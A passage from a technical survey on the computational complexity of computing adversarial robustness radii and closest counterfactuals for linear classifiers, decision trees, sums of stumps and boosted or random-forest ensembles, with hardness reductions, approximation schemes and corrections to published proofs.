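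The distance question is W[1]-hard in the number of trees k, a result that Bassan and colleagues credit to Ordyniak and colleagues (2024). Under a standard assumption, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of k times a fixed power of the input length. The question is harder for k linear models. It is already NP-hard when k = 2, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the input length, even if the exponent may depend on k.

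The difference comes from the conditions each model imposes. A leaf restricts each feature separately, so it is easy to check whether several leaves are compatible, whereas a linear voter's condition can involve all the features jointly.

### Features between 0 and 1

In an appendix, Bassan and colleagues say that their completeness proofs for linear models carry over to continuous inputs. For the existence question with a fixed number of voters, this cannot be right unless P = NP, because that question can be solved in polynomial time with linear programs. In the example with T = 17, continuous inputs allow taking all of 13 and half of 8, which gives 13 + 4 = 17.

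The claim does hold for the distance question if distance means the number of changed features and each feature is limited to the range from 0 to 1. (The convex programs above do not cover ℓ0.) To see this, start from the version of subset sum that requires exactly k numbers, and let M be larger than every zᵢ. Again x is all zeros and one voter always says "no". The other two say "yes" under these conditions:

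- the sum of (M + zᵢ)xᵢ is at least kM + T
- the sum of (M − zᵢ)xᵢ is at least kM − T.

If both conditions hold, adding them shows that the xᵢ sum to at least k. When at most k features have changed, this is possible only if exactly k features equal 1 and the rest equal 0. The k chosen numbers then sum to at least T by the first condition and at most T by the second. An input with the other label therefore exists within ℓ0 distance k exactly when some k of the numbers add up to T.

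A linear program still comes within two features of the minimum. It minimizes the sum of the xᵢ subject to the two conditions and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1.

- The program's minimum is at most the true number of changes, since each changed feature adds at most 1 to the sum.
- Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region. Besides the limits on single features there are only two inequalities, so at a corner at most two features lie strictly between 0 and 1.
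- Every other changed feature equals 1 and adds a full 1 to the sum.

The corner solution therefore changes at most two features more than necessary.

### Many voters and real-valued features

An older result in geometry settles the existence question for votes of linear classifiers with continuous features, although Artelt and colleagues describe such features as largely unexplored in the complexity theory of counterfactuals. Each classifier's rejection is a linear inequality in the input, so the question is whether more than half of these inequalities can hold at once.

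Johnson and Preparata (1978), in *The densest hemisphere problem*, studied a form of the problem from political science. Each of N vectors P describes one voter's preferences on d issues, and the aim is to find a position x with P·x > 0 for as many voters as possible. They proved that deciding whether at least K of the inequalities can hold at once is NP-complete, whether the inequalities are strict or non-strict.

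The reduction starts from the problem of satisfying a given number of clauses with two literals each. Every Boolean variable gets a coordinate pᵢ whose sign represents its value, and another coordinate, u, sets the scale. The inequalities serve three purposes.

- One large group forces u to be positive.
- For each variable, another group contains many variants of 4pᵢ − 2u ≥ 0 and −4pᵢ − 2u ≥ 0. At most half of these can hold, and reaching the required total forces |pᵢ| to be at least u/4, so that every variable has a definite value.
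- Each clause gives one inequality. For "x₁ is true or x₂ is false" it is 4p₁ − 4p₂ + u ≥ 0. If both alternatives fail, the left side is at most −u − u + u = −u, so the inequality fails too.

The first two groups are so large that no gain among the clauses can make up for breaking them. All coefficients lie between −4 and 4, so this construction, unlike the subset-sum one, does not depend on large numbers.

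Two adjustments make the result apply to majority votes. First, each voter gets the score 1 − P·x, so it accepts the origin and rejects when P·x > 1. If P·x > 0 for every vector P in some set, scaling x up makes P·x > 1 for all of them, so the answer stays the same. Second, K is more than half of N in the construction, so adding 2K − N − 1 voters that always accept makes K rejections exactly a majority. The existence question is therefore NP-hard for real-valued features when the number of voters is not fixed.

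The constant voters are essential because, without them and with N odd, almost any x would lead to a solution. If no P·x is zero, either x or −x satisfies more than half of the inequalities P·x > 0, and that vector can then be scaled as needed. The same observation gives a simple way to approximate the maximum number of inequalities that can hold together. Amaldi and Kann (1995), in *The complexity and approximability of finding maximum feasible subsystems of linear relations*, showed that this number can be approximated within a factor of 2, but not within every constant factor unless P = NP. The factor of 2 applies to the number of votes and gives no guarantee about the distance.

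Training a linear classifier with as few errors as possible is the same problem with the roles exchanged, since the training examples take the place of the voters and the unknown weights take the place of the input. Munteanu, Omlor and Phillips (2026), in *Hardness of High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, cite Guruswami and Raghavendra's result that it is NP-hard to tell whether some linear classifier agrees with nearly all the labels or none agrees with much more than half. In terms of votes, it is hard to tell whether some input gets nearly all the votes or no input gets much more than half.

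The problem becomes tractable again if the number of features d is fixed, even with many voters. With two features, the boundaries of 100 voters divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable vote patterns. Solving one convex program per region gives the radius. With N voters, the number of regions grows like Nᵈ. For their version of the problem, Johnson and Preparata give an algorithm whose running time grows like Nᵈ⁻¹ log N, and they recommend it for about four dimensions or fewer.

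The exponent probably has to grow with d. For the training problem with N examples, Munteanu and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on a running time of Nᵈ by any fixed power of N, assuming a conjecture about how long it takes to detect d + 1 points on a common hyperplane. The bound holds without the conjecture for algorithms that use only tests of which side of a hyperplane each point lies on.

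## Single decision trees and sums of one-split trees

When the features are real numbers, each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold, which bounds that feature from above or below. The inputs that reach a given leaf therefore form an axis-aligned box, with each feature restricted to an interval. The robustness radius of an input is its distance to the nearest box with the other label.

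### The nearest box

To enter a box, a feature that is already inside its interval can stay where it is, and a feature outside has to move at least to the nearest end. Making exactly these moves leads to the nearest point of the box in every ℓp norm, because any other point of the box requires at least as large a change to each feature. (As with linear classifiers, that point may lie just outside the box, on its edge, so the distance is an infimum.)

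Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the exact ℓ∞ radius this way. Listing the boxes and measuring the distance to each takes time proportional to Nd for a tree with N nodes and d features. A single traversal of the tree reduces this to N. The algorithm keeps track of the current interval for each feature and the distance from x to the current box. A split narrows only one interval, so the new distance is the larger of the old distance and the distance from x to the narrowed interval. At each leaf with the other label, the algorithm compares the distance with the smallest one found so far. (The printed pseudocode starts that smallest distance at zero, so it would always return zero. It should start at infinity.)

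*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the leaf-by-leaf method to the other ℓp norms, again using a single traversal of the tree. For finite p, the algorithm tracks the sum of the p-th powers of the moves instead of the largest move, and at each split it updates the term for the feature being tested.

Take x = (1, 2) and a tree whose root tests whether x₁ > 7. If so, the tree accepts. Otherwise, it tests whether x₂ > 6 and rejects if not. If x₂ > 6, it tests whether x₁ > 4, accepts if so and rejects otherwise.

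| Leaf | Box | Label | Moves from x | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ ≤ 6 | reject | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | x₁ ≤ 4, x₂ > 6 | reject | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 < x₁ ≤ 7, x₂ > 6 | accept | (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| D | x₁ > 7 | accept | (6, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The tree rejects x, so the radius is the distance from x to the nearer of the two accepting leaves, C and D. It is 6 in ℓ1, where D is nearer, but 5 in ℓ2 and 4 in ℓ∞, where C is nearer.

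In the survey by Artelt and colleagues, decision trees are among the few kinds of single model for which finding the closest counterfactual is not hard.

### Sums of stumps

A stump is a decision tree with a single split. One stump is a crude classifier, but a sum of many can work well. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) note in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that the original AdaBoost algorithm used stumps and that stumps were fast enough for real-time face detection. A sum-of-stumps classifier accepts x if the sum of its stumps' outputs, F(x), is at least zero.

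Since each stump tests one feature, we can group the stumps by feature:

F(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

Here gⱼ is the sum of the stumps that split feature j. It is a step function, because k stumps on one feature divide the line into at most k + 1 intervals and gⱼ is constant on each.

This gives an attacker a set of options for each feature. Suppose x₁ = 2, and one stump lowers the score by 4 once x₁ reaches 3, while another lowers it by a further 1 once x₁ reaches 5. The attacker can leave x₁ alone, increase it by 1 to lower the score by 4, or increase it by 3 to lower the score by 5.

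The existence question is easy for sums of stumps. We can answer it by putting every feature in the interval where its gⱼ is lowest (or highest, if the classifier rejects x) and checking whether the label changes. Sums of deeper trees have no such test, because their features don't contribute separately. The rest of this discussion assumes that the classifier accepts x, so the attacker wants to lower the score.

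### Fast algorithms for ℓ∞ and ℓ0

Under ℓ∞, a change of size at most ε can move each feature by up to ε, regardless of how far the others move. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore minimize each gⱼ separately over the values within ε of xⱼ and add up the minima. A change of size at most ε can alter the label exactly when this sum is negative. For N stumps, this takes time proportional to N log N, mostly to sort the thresholds.

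The same idea gives the radius without bisection. As ε grows, the lowest reachable score falls only when ε reaches the distance from x to some threshold, so the radius has at most N candidates. One sweep through the thresholds in order of distance finds the first candidate at which the score can become negative.

Under ℓ0, a changed feature counts as 1 however far it moves, so each changed feature can move to the interval that lowers the score most. Wang and colleagues sort the features by the largest drop in score that each can produce, and change them in that order until the label flips. This is the same greedy algorithm used for linear classifiers with 0/1 features, and it is exact in both cases because the total drop is the sum of the drops from each feature.

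Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, apply this greedy rule to any model that adds up functions of single features, provided that the minimum and maximum of each function are easy to compute. They also state that the ℓ0 distance question is NP-complete when each function is a boosted tree ensemble over a continuous feature. For ordinary threshold splits, this claim cannot be right unless P = NP. An ensemble with k splits on a single feature is constant on each of at most k + 1 intervals, so checking every interval gives the minimum and maximum that the greedy rule needs.

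### Why the norms in between are hard

Wang and colleagues prove that the distance question for sums of stumps is NP-complete for every p strictly between 0 and ∞. The reduction starts from a knapsack instance in which item i has weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, the weight limit is L and the target value is V, all positive whole numbers. Each item gets its own feature and its own stump, and x is the origin. With two boundary cases in the published proof corrected, the construction is as follows:

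- Stump i outputs 0 if xᵢ is below wᵢ^(1/p) and −vᵢ otherwise.
- A constant V − ½ is added to the sum, so the classifier accepts x.
- The stated distance is L^(1/p).

Selecting a set S of items corresponds to moving their features exactly to their thresholds. The score becomes V − ½ minus the total value of S, which is negative exactly when that value is at least V. The p-th power of the size of the change is the sum of (wᵢ^(1/p))^p over S, which is the total weight of S, so the change has size at most L^(1/p) exactly when the total weight is at most L. Moving features past their thresholds, or moving them without reaching a threshold, increases the distance without lowering the score. An input with the other label therefore exists within distance L^(1/p) exactly when the knapsack instance has a solution.

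If p ≠ 1, the thresholds may be irrational, but we can round them down slightly and round L^(1/p) up slightly. Because the weights are integers, this cannot change the answer as long as the total error in the p-th powers stays below 1.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) gives another hardness proof for ℓ1, by reduction from subset sum. Its extension to p > 1 fails as printed. For example, no subset of {3, 4} sums to 5, but for p = 2 the reduction turns this instance into two stumps that an attacker can defeat within the stated distance, because 3² + 4² = 5². The hardness result still holds for p > 1, since Wang and colleagues' construction covers that case.

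The problem is hard because the features share a single limit on the total change. Suppose that limit is 5, and three stumps, each on its own feature, have thresholds at distances 3, 4 and 5 from x.

- Under ℓ∞, the attacker can cross all three thresholds at once.
- Under ℓ2, the squares of the moves have to fit into a budget of 25. Crossing the first two thresholds uses 9 + 16 = 25, and crossing the third uses 25 on its own. The attacker has to choose, and with many features there can be exponentially many affordable combinations.
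- Under ℓ0, the features share a budget too, but every crossing costs 1, so the attacker simply takes the crossings with the largest gains.

As in the knapsack problem for linear classifiers with 0/1 features, feature changes are all-or-nothing and add different amounts to the size of the perturbation. They are all-or-nothing here even though the features are continuous, because a stump's output does not change until the feature reaches the threshold.

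### A dynamic program for certified lower bounds

Wang and colleagues also give a fast method for certifying that no input within a stated distance gets the other label. Let D(ε, j) be the lowest total that the first j features can reach with a budget of ε. For ℓ1,

D(ε, j) = minimum over δ between 0 and ε of D(ε − δ, j − 1) + Cⱼ(δ)

where Cⱼ(δ) is the lowest value of gⱼ within distance δ of xⱼ. If D(ε, d) is at least zero, the label cannot change within ε.

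Budgets are real numbers, so the algorithm uses only multiples of a small step ν. Rounding could make it miss an attack, so it allows the attacker one extra step per feature. A nonnegative result is therefore a valid certificate, but a negative result does not show whether an attack exists.

For ℓ1, the largest distance the method certifies falls short of the radius by at most about ν for each feature the stumps use. This additive bound does not give an approximation ratio, because the certified distance can be zero when the radius is smaller than the possible shortfall.

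The published recursion subtracts δ from ε for every p, which is unsafe for p > 1. Under ℓ2, the change (3, 4) has size 5, but the recursion counts it as 3 + 4 = 7 and misses it when ε = 5. Subtracting δ^p from ε^p fixes this, since the change then uses 9 + 16 = 25 of the available 25. Calzavara and colleagues use p-th powers in a similar table, and they round each power down and the limit up so that rounding never excludes an allowed change.

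Wang and colleagues compared the ℓ1 version with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact integer program. On each of five datasets, they trained a sum of 20 stumps with Andriushchenko and Hein's method, which targets ℓ∞ robustness. The verified error is the percentage of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that the verification method cannot certify at the stated distance. The last column gives the exact verified error when an attacker may change any one feature freely.

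| Dataset | ℓ1 distance | Exact solver, ℓ1 | Dynamic program, ℓ1 | One free change, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 95.62% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.1 | 10.45% | 10.55% | 16.35% |
| MNIST digits, 1 vs. 5 | 0.3 | 3.30% | 3.35% | 4.50% |
| MNIST digits, 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 9.64% | 9.69% | 26.43% |

The dynamic program came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact solver on every dataset and took at most 1.3 milliseconds per input, compared with 17 to 110 milliseconds for the solver. The sums had only 20 stumps, few enough for the exact solver to handle with little difficulty, so these 2020 results are better evidence of the method's speed than of its accuracy on large sums.

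The speed matters because training computes a bound for every example each time it adds a stump. On the task of telling 2 from 6, with 40 stumps and an ℓ1 distance of 1, the verified error was 99.49% after ordinary training, 44.22% after ℓ∞-robust training and 33.46% after training with the ℓ1 bound. However, training with the ℓ1 bound led to more errors on unaltered images than ℓ∞-robust training did, 7.73% compared with 3.91%.

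The ℓ0 results show why a guarantee for one norm can't be assumed to hold for another. The diabetes data has 8 features and the breast cancer data has 10. For nearly every input these models had classified correctly, a large change to one feature was enough to cause a misclassification.

### Approximating the radius within 1 + ε

In the rounding scheme for linear classifiers with unequal costs, each feature was either flipped or left unchanged. The scheme also works when each feature has several options, so it applies to sums of stumps.

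For each feature j, option s moves xⱼ into interval s. Its weight cⱼₛ is the p-th power of the distance from xⱼ to that interval, and its gain gⱼₛ is the resulting fall in the score. Leaving the feature alone is an option with zero weight and zero gain. The task is then a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which we choose exactly one option for each feature so that the total gain reaches the margin m at the lowest total weight.

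If the costs are whole numbers, the table from the linear case solves it exactly, except that each entry now compares the whole menu for feature j instead of two options:

G(j, t) = maximum over options s with cⱼₛ ≤ t of gⱼₛ + G(j − 1, t − cⱼₛ)

As before, G(j, t) is the largest total gain available from the first j features at a total cost of at most t.

For arbitrary costs, let OPT be the minimum total cost and C the largest single cost in a selection that achieves it. If options with zero cost are enough, OPT is zero and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the algorithm again tries every possible value of C, discards the options that cost more than C, and rounds the remaining costs up to multiples of K = εC/d.

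The earlier proof still applies because a selection contains exactly one option per feature, however many options each menu has. When the guess for C is correct, rounding adds less than dK = εC to the cost of the best selection, and C is at most OPT. The algorithm therefore returns a selection whose cost is between OPT and (1 + ε)OPT.

N stumps give at most N options for changing a feature, and so at most N guesses. Each guess needs a table with about d²/ε columns, and filling a column requires trying every option once. The total time therefore grows like N²d²/ε. For 20 stumps on 20 different features and ε = 0.1, that is about 1.6 million steps.

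The robustness radius of a sum of stumps is thus NP-hard to compute exactly for 0 < p < ∞, but easy to approximate. *Robustifying Sparse Matrix Multiplication* (2026) proves a faster version of the approximation result, whose running time is nearly proportional to the number of options when ε is fixed. It states the problem with an upper limit on total weight instead of a lower limit on total gain. One form converts into the other if an option's weight is defined as the best gain on its menu minus its own gain. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already defined the minimum-cost problem in the form used here, although the 2026 paper suggests that nobody had explicitly considered it before.

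The exact problem is hard only when the costs are large numbers. If the features are pixel values from 0 to 255, no ℓ1 cost exceeds 255, and the table gives the exact radius in polynomial time without rounding. *Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Small Items* (2026) gives an exact algorithm whose running time grows at most like the number of options plus w⁴, where w is the largest difference in cost between two options for the same feature.

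### From p-th powers back to distances

For a radius r, the rounding scheme outputs a value between r^p and (1 + ε)r^p. The p-th root of that value therefore lies between r and (1 + ε)^(1/p) · r.

Taking the pth root improves the ratio if p > 1. In ℓ2, for example, a factor of 1.21 in the squared distance becomes a factor of 1.1 in the distance. The ratio gets worse if p < 1, and for p = ½ a factor of 1.1 becomes 1.21. Running the scheme with ε = (1 + η)^p − 1, which is about pη when η is small, guarantees a ratio of 1 + η for the distance. The running time remains polynomial for any fixed p.

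When p is large, the ℓ∞ algorithm approximates the ℓp radius well. It finds a change that moves no feature by more than the ℓ∞ radius, so the ℓp size of that change is at most d^(1/p) times the ℓ∞ radius, where d is the number of features. The ℓ∞ radius never exceeds the ℓp radius, so the approximation ratio is at most d^(1/p). With 100 features, this bound is 100 for ℓ1, 10 for ℓ2 and about 1.26 for ℓ20.

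## Why boosted trees and random forests admit no approximation

For a sum of stumps, it is easy to check whether any input gets the other label, because the best interval for one feature doesn't depend on the values of the others. This is no longer true when a path in a tree can contain two or more splits, as it can in most boosted trees and random forests. For these ensembles, deciding whether any input gets the other label is NP-complete, which rules out both computing and approximating the radius.

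### A formula written as trees

Kantchelian and colleagues prove hardness by reduction from 3-SAT. Given a formula with m clauses, they assign each variable its own feature, where xᵢ > 0.5 means that variable i is true. Features can be real numbers, since only whether they exceed 0.5 matters.

Each clause becomes one tree, which tests the clause's three variables in turn. As soon as a test shows that one of the three alternatives holds, the path ends in a leaf with value +1. Only one path gets through all three tests without finding a true alternative, and it ends in a leaf with value −m. Adding up the m trees gives the score:

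- If every clause holds, every tree outputs 1 and the score is m.
- If some clause fails, its tree outputs −m. The other m − 1 trees contribute at most m − 1, so the score is at most −1.

The ensemble therefore accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy the formula. Take these three clauses:

- x₁ or x₂ or x₃
- x₁ or x₂ or x₄
- not x₁, or x₃ or x₄

| Input | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score | Label |
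|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | −3 | −3 | 1 | −5 | reject |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | reject |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | reject |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | reject |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | accept |

At the origin the Hamming radius is 1, because making x₂ true is enough. If the features are real numbers, x₂ only has to pass 0.5, so the radius is 0.5 in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.

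For a general formula, we first run the ensemble on the origin. If it accepts, the formula is satisfiable. If it rejects, some input gets the other label exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether such an input exists would therefore solve 3-SAT. The existence problem is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. The construction does not use a distance, so the result holds for every norm and for any other measure of an attacker's effort.

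Cui, Chen and colleagues had already shown in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees* (2015) that finding the best change to a tree ensemble's input is NP-hard. Their proof starts from the problem of satisfying as many conjunctions as possible from a given list, which might include "x₁ is true and x₂ is false". Conjunctions suit trees because each leaf corresponds to one.

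### Votes instead of sums

In a random forest that decides by majority, every tree has one vote, so a failed clause cannot count m times as much as a satisfied one. Adding m − 1 single-leaf trees that always vote "no" solves this problem, as constant voters did for linear classifiers. In the example above, this adds two trees, for a total of five. The input (0, 1, 0, 0) then gets three "yes" votes, which is a majority, while (1, 0, 0, 0) gets only two.

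*On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) uses the mirror image of this construction. It starts from a disjunction of n conjunctions and adds n − 1 trees that always vote "yes". *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) states that both kinds of formula convert into an equivalent forest in linear time. No translation from forests back to either kind of formula keeps the size polynomial, so forests are more compact.

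With m constant trees instead of m − 1, a satisfying assignment produces an exact tie. *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)* (2022) uses this version to show that deciding whether a forest ties on some input is NP-complete. Counting the ties is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) call the existence question the homogeneous problem and use its hardness to show that several kinds of explanation are also hard to compute. One kind is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the label. That set is empty exactly when no input gets the other label, so finding it answers the existence question.

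Compressing an ensemble is hard for the same reason. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) studies how to prune boosted trees without changing any prediction. It uses a construction by Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), which turns a 3-SAT formula into an ensemble that rejects every input if the formula is unsatisfiable. A perfect pruning method would leave a single tree that always rejects exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the pruning problem is NP-hard.

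### When both labels are known to occur

Kantchelian and colleagues also give a fast approximate attack, but they do not analyze how hard it is to guarantee an approximation ratio. Their hardness proof implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite ratio unless P = NP, because such an algorithm would distinguish infinite radii from finite ones and so decide whether any input is classified differently.

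This argument relies on infinite radii, which may rarely matter in practice. A bank whose model has approved some applicants and rejected others already knows that both labels occur. A fast algorithm might still approximate the radius if it were given an input with the other label.

Approximation remains hard even when an input with the other label is easy to find, as one additional tree shows. Add a new feature z, which is 0 at the starting input, and a stump that outputs m² if z ≥ R and 0 otherwise. The clause trees never add up to less than −m², so the ensemble accepts every input with z ≥ R, and raising z to R gives the other label. When z < R, the ensemble still accepts only satisfying assignments.

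Suppose the formula has n variables and the ensemble rejects the origin. The radius there depends on whether the formula is satisfiable:

- If it is, moving at most n features from 0 to just past 0.5 changes the label. The radius is at most n/2 in every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1.
- If it is not, the only way to change the label is to raise z, so the radius is R.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation ratio α, and choose R larger than αn/2. The algorithm's answer is at most αn/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least R if it is unsatisfiable, so comparing the answer with R decides 3-SAT. For the four-variable example and a ratio of 1,000, R = 2,001 is large enough.

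The ratio α can be very large because writing R into the model takes only as many digits as R has. A threshold of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, takes one stump and about a thousand binary digits. If N is the number of nodes in the ensemble and p is any polynomial, one can write down an R above 2^p(N) · n/2 in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of 2^p(N), even if it receives an input with the other label.

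Limiting the features to a range does not help either. If they must lie between 0 and 1, we can put the stump's threshold at 1 and lower the clause trees' thresholds from 0.5 to 0.5/R. All the relevant distances shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

The result implies that, if P ≠ NP, for any fast method of computing certified lower bounds there are ensembles on which the bound is smaller than the radius by an exponentially large factor, and for any fast attack there are ensembles on which the closest input it finds is farther away than the radius by such a factor.

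### Features that are 0 or 1

The extra stump does not work for ℓ0 or for 0/1 features, where changing z by any amount counts as one change. An exponential ratio is impossible in these settings once an input with the other label is known. With N features, the Hamming distance between two different inputs is between 1 and N, so the distance to the known input is at most N times the radius.

It is hard to do much better than this. We can replace z by K new features, all initially 0, and replace the stump by a tree that tests them one after another and outputs m² only if all K are 1, so changing only some of them does not affect its output. The radius at the origin is then at most n if the formula is satisfiable and exactly K if it is not, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below K/n unless P = NP. For n = 100 and K = 1,000,000, this excludes every ratio below 10,000.

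Let K = nᶜ for a fixed number c > 1. When n is large, nearly all the features are new, so N is close to K and the excluded ratio K/n = nᶜ⁻¹ is roughly N^(1−1/c). Choosing a large enough c brings the exponent as close to 1 as we like. For instance, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of N^0.99, while any known input of the other label achieves a ratio of N.

### Two splits per path are enough

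The clause trees in Kantchelian and colleagues' proof have depth 3, meaning that their longest paths contain three splits. Shortening the clauses to two alternatives gives trees of depth 2, but the resulting satisfiability problem, 2-SAT, has a fast algorithm. The problem becomes hard again if we must decide whether some assignment satisfies at least t of the m clauses, for a given target t. This is MAX-2-SAT, the NP-complete problem from which Johnson and Preparata's result on linear inequalities starts.

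Each clause becomes a tree with two splits and three leaves, which outputs 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. Adding the constant −t gives

score = (number of clauses that hold) − t

The ensemble accepts an input exactly when at least t clauses hold, so the existence question is NP-complete for trees of depth 2. This proof needs no large leaf values.

For example, there are four possible clauses on two variables: "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂". Every assignment satisfies exactly three of the four, so the ensemble accepts every input when t = 3 and rejects every input when t = 4.

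The same trees work in a majority vote. If t is more than half of m, adding 2t − m − 1 trees that always vote "no" brings the total to 2t − 1, so t votes are the smallest majority. If t is at most half of m, the answer is always yes, because an assignment and its opposite together satisfy every clause at least once, so one of the two satisfies at least half of the clauses.

Mišić (2017), in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, published a closely related proof for a different purpose. He asks how to set inputs that people control, such as prices or the design of a drug, so that an ensemble's prediction is as high as possible. His reduction starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the fewest nodes of a network that touch every link. It uses two kinds of tree:

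- Each node has a stump that lowers the score by 1 if the node is selected.
- Each link has a tree of depth 2 that lowers the score by one more than the number of nodes if neither end of the link is selected.

The penalty for leaving an edge uncovered is larger than the total penalty for selecting every vertex, so the maximum score is minus the size of the smallest vertex cover. Adding a constant k to the score turns this maximization into an existence question, because some selection of vertices then scores at least zero exactly when the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices.

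The inapproximability arguments also work at depth 2. For real-valued features, the stump on z has depth 1, and in the MAX-2-SAT construction it only has to output t. For 0/1 features, the tree that tests all K new features is deep, but shallow trees can replace it. For each pair of consecutive new features, a tree of depth 2 outputs −(m + 1) if they differ. A stump on the first new feature outputs t if that feature is 1. The score can reach zero only if the new features are all equal, and it always does if they are all 1.

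For sums of stumps, which are trees of depth 1, fast algorithms approximate the radius within a factor of 1 + ε for any finite p and compute it exactly for ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Already at depth 2, no fast algorithm can achieve a useful approximation ratio.

Shallow trees make the problem hard only if there are many of them, since the existence and distance questions take polynomial time for a fixed number of trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

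### Searching for small changes

With 0/1 features, one can search within radius k by trying every set of at most k changes and running the model on each result. Ordyniak and colleagues note that for fixed k this takes polynomial time for any model that is fast to run. But the exponent is k, so the search grows quickly with the radius. With 784 features, there are about 80 million sets of three changes and about 2 × 10²² sets of ten.

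A reduction from clique shows why a much faster search is unlikely, again with trees of depth at most 2. Give each of the n nodes in a network a 0/1 feature that records whether the node is selected, and build the ensemble from three parts:

- a stump for each node, which outputs 1 if the node is selected
- a tree of depth 2 for each pair of nodes without a link, which outputs −n if both are selected
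- the constant −k

If the selection contains a pair without a link, the penalty of n outweighs everything the stumps can add, so the score is negative. Otherwise, the score is the number of selected nodes minus k. The ensemble therefore accepts exactly the groups of k or more nodes that are all linked to one another. Starting from the empty selection, k changes are enough to reach an accepted selection exactly when the network contains such a group of size k.

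The distance question for tree ensembles is thus W[1]-hard in the number of changes k, as it is in the number of trees. Ordyniak and colleagues prove the same for plain majority votes of constant-size trees.

### A theorem about distance plus error

Artelt and colleagues published an inapproximability theorem for tree ensembles in January 2026, alongside similar ones for ReLU networks and k-NN. It concerns models that output a number h(x′), the average of their trees' outputs, instead of a label. The aim is to bring this number close to a desired value y without changing the input much:

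minimize (h(x′) − y)² + λ · cost of the change

Here λ is a positive weight, the inputs are 0 or 1, and the cost can be the Hamming distance or any other measure that is at most polynomially large. By the theorem, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this minimum within a factor of 2^p(n), for any polynomial p, where n is the number of nodes in the trees.

The proof builds one tree for each of c clauses, as Kantchelian and colleagues do, but with different leaf values. A tree outputs 0 if its clause holds and cM if the clause fails, so the average over the c trees is M times the number of failed clauses. The proof sets the desired value y to 0, λ to 1, and M large enough that M² exceeds 2^p(n) times the largest possible cost D.

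If some assignment satisfies the formula, that assignment has zero error and a total of at most D. The approximation algorithm must then return an input whose total is at most 2^p(n) · D, which is less than M². Every input that violates a clause has a squared error of at least M², so the returned input satisfies the formula.

For example, suppose there are 100 features, distance is measured by Hamming distance, and the algorithm guarantees an answer within a factor of one million of the minimum. The largest possible distance is 100, and M = 10,001 is large enough. If a satisfying assignment exists, its total is at most 100, so the algorithm's answer is at most 100 million. An input that breaks at least one clause has a total of at least 10,001², or 100,020,001.

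The gap comes entirely from the squared error. The distances are at most 100 in both cases, so the theorem's exponential factor does not apply to distance.

Artelt and colleagues argue that their theorems implicitly cover minimizing distance alone, because a sufficiently small λ recovers that problem. The argument fails because it makes minimizing distance a special case of minimizing the weighted sum, and a general problem can be hard even when some of its special cases are easy. Sums of stumps, for example, are an easy special case of tree ensembles.

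The theorem does not apply to the robustness radius, but the construction in its proof does. A classifier that accepts an input when the model's output is below M/2 accepts exactly the satisfying assignments. Deciding whether it accepts at least one input is therefore NP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a finite approximation ratio for the radius unless P = NP. If an input with the other label is known, the exponential factor no longer applies to Hamming distance, and the limit is the nearly N-fold ratio derived above.

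## Exact solvers and bounds for trained tree ensembles

For many trained tree ensembles, a general-purpose solver finds the exact robustness radius in seconds. This is consistent with the hardness proof, which uses trees built from the clauses of a logical formula rather than from data. The solver can take an hour per input on large boosted ensembles, and it was still running after a day on one ensemble trained to resist attacks. Faster methods bound the radius for such models from below, above or both.

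### The radius as an integer program

A mixed-integer program minimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search for the nearest differently labelled input into such a program and illustrate it on a single tree with two features. With thresholds that match their objective function, the tree works as follows:

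- The root tests whether x₁ < 2.
- If so, a second node tests whether x₁ < 1. Inputs that pass reach leaf 1, with value −2, and the others reach leaf 2, with value 1.
- If not, a third node tests whether x₂ < 1. Inputs that pass reach leaf 3, with value 1, and the others reach leaf 4, with value 2.

The starting input is (0, 3). It reaches leaf 1, so its score is −2 and the tree rejects it.

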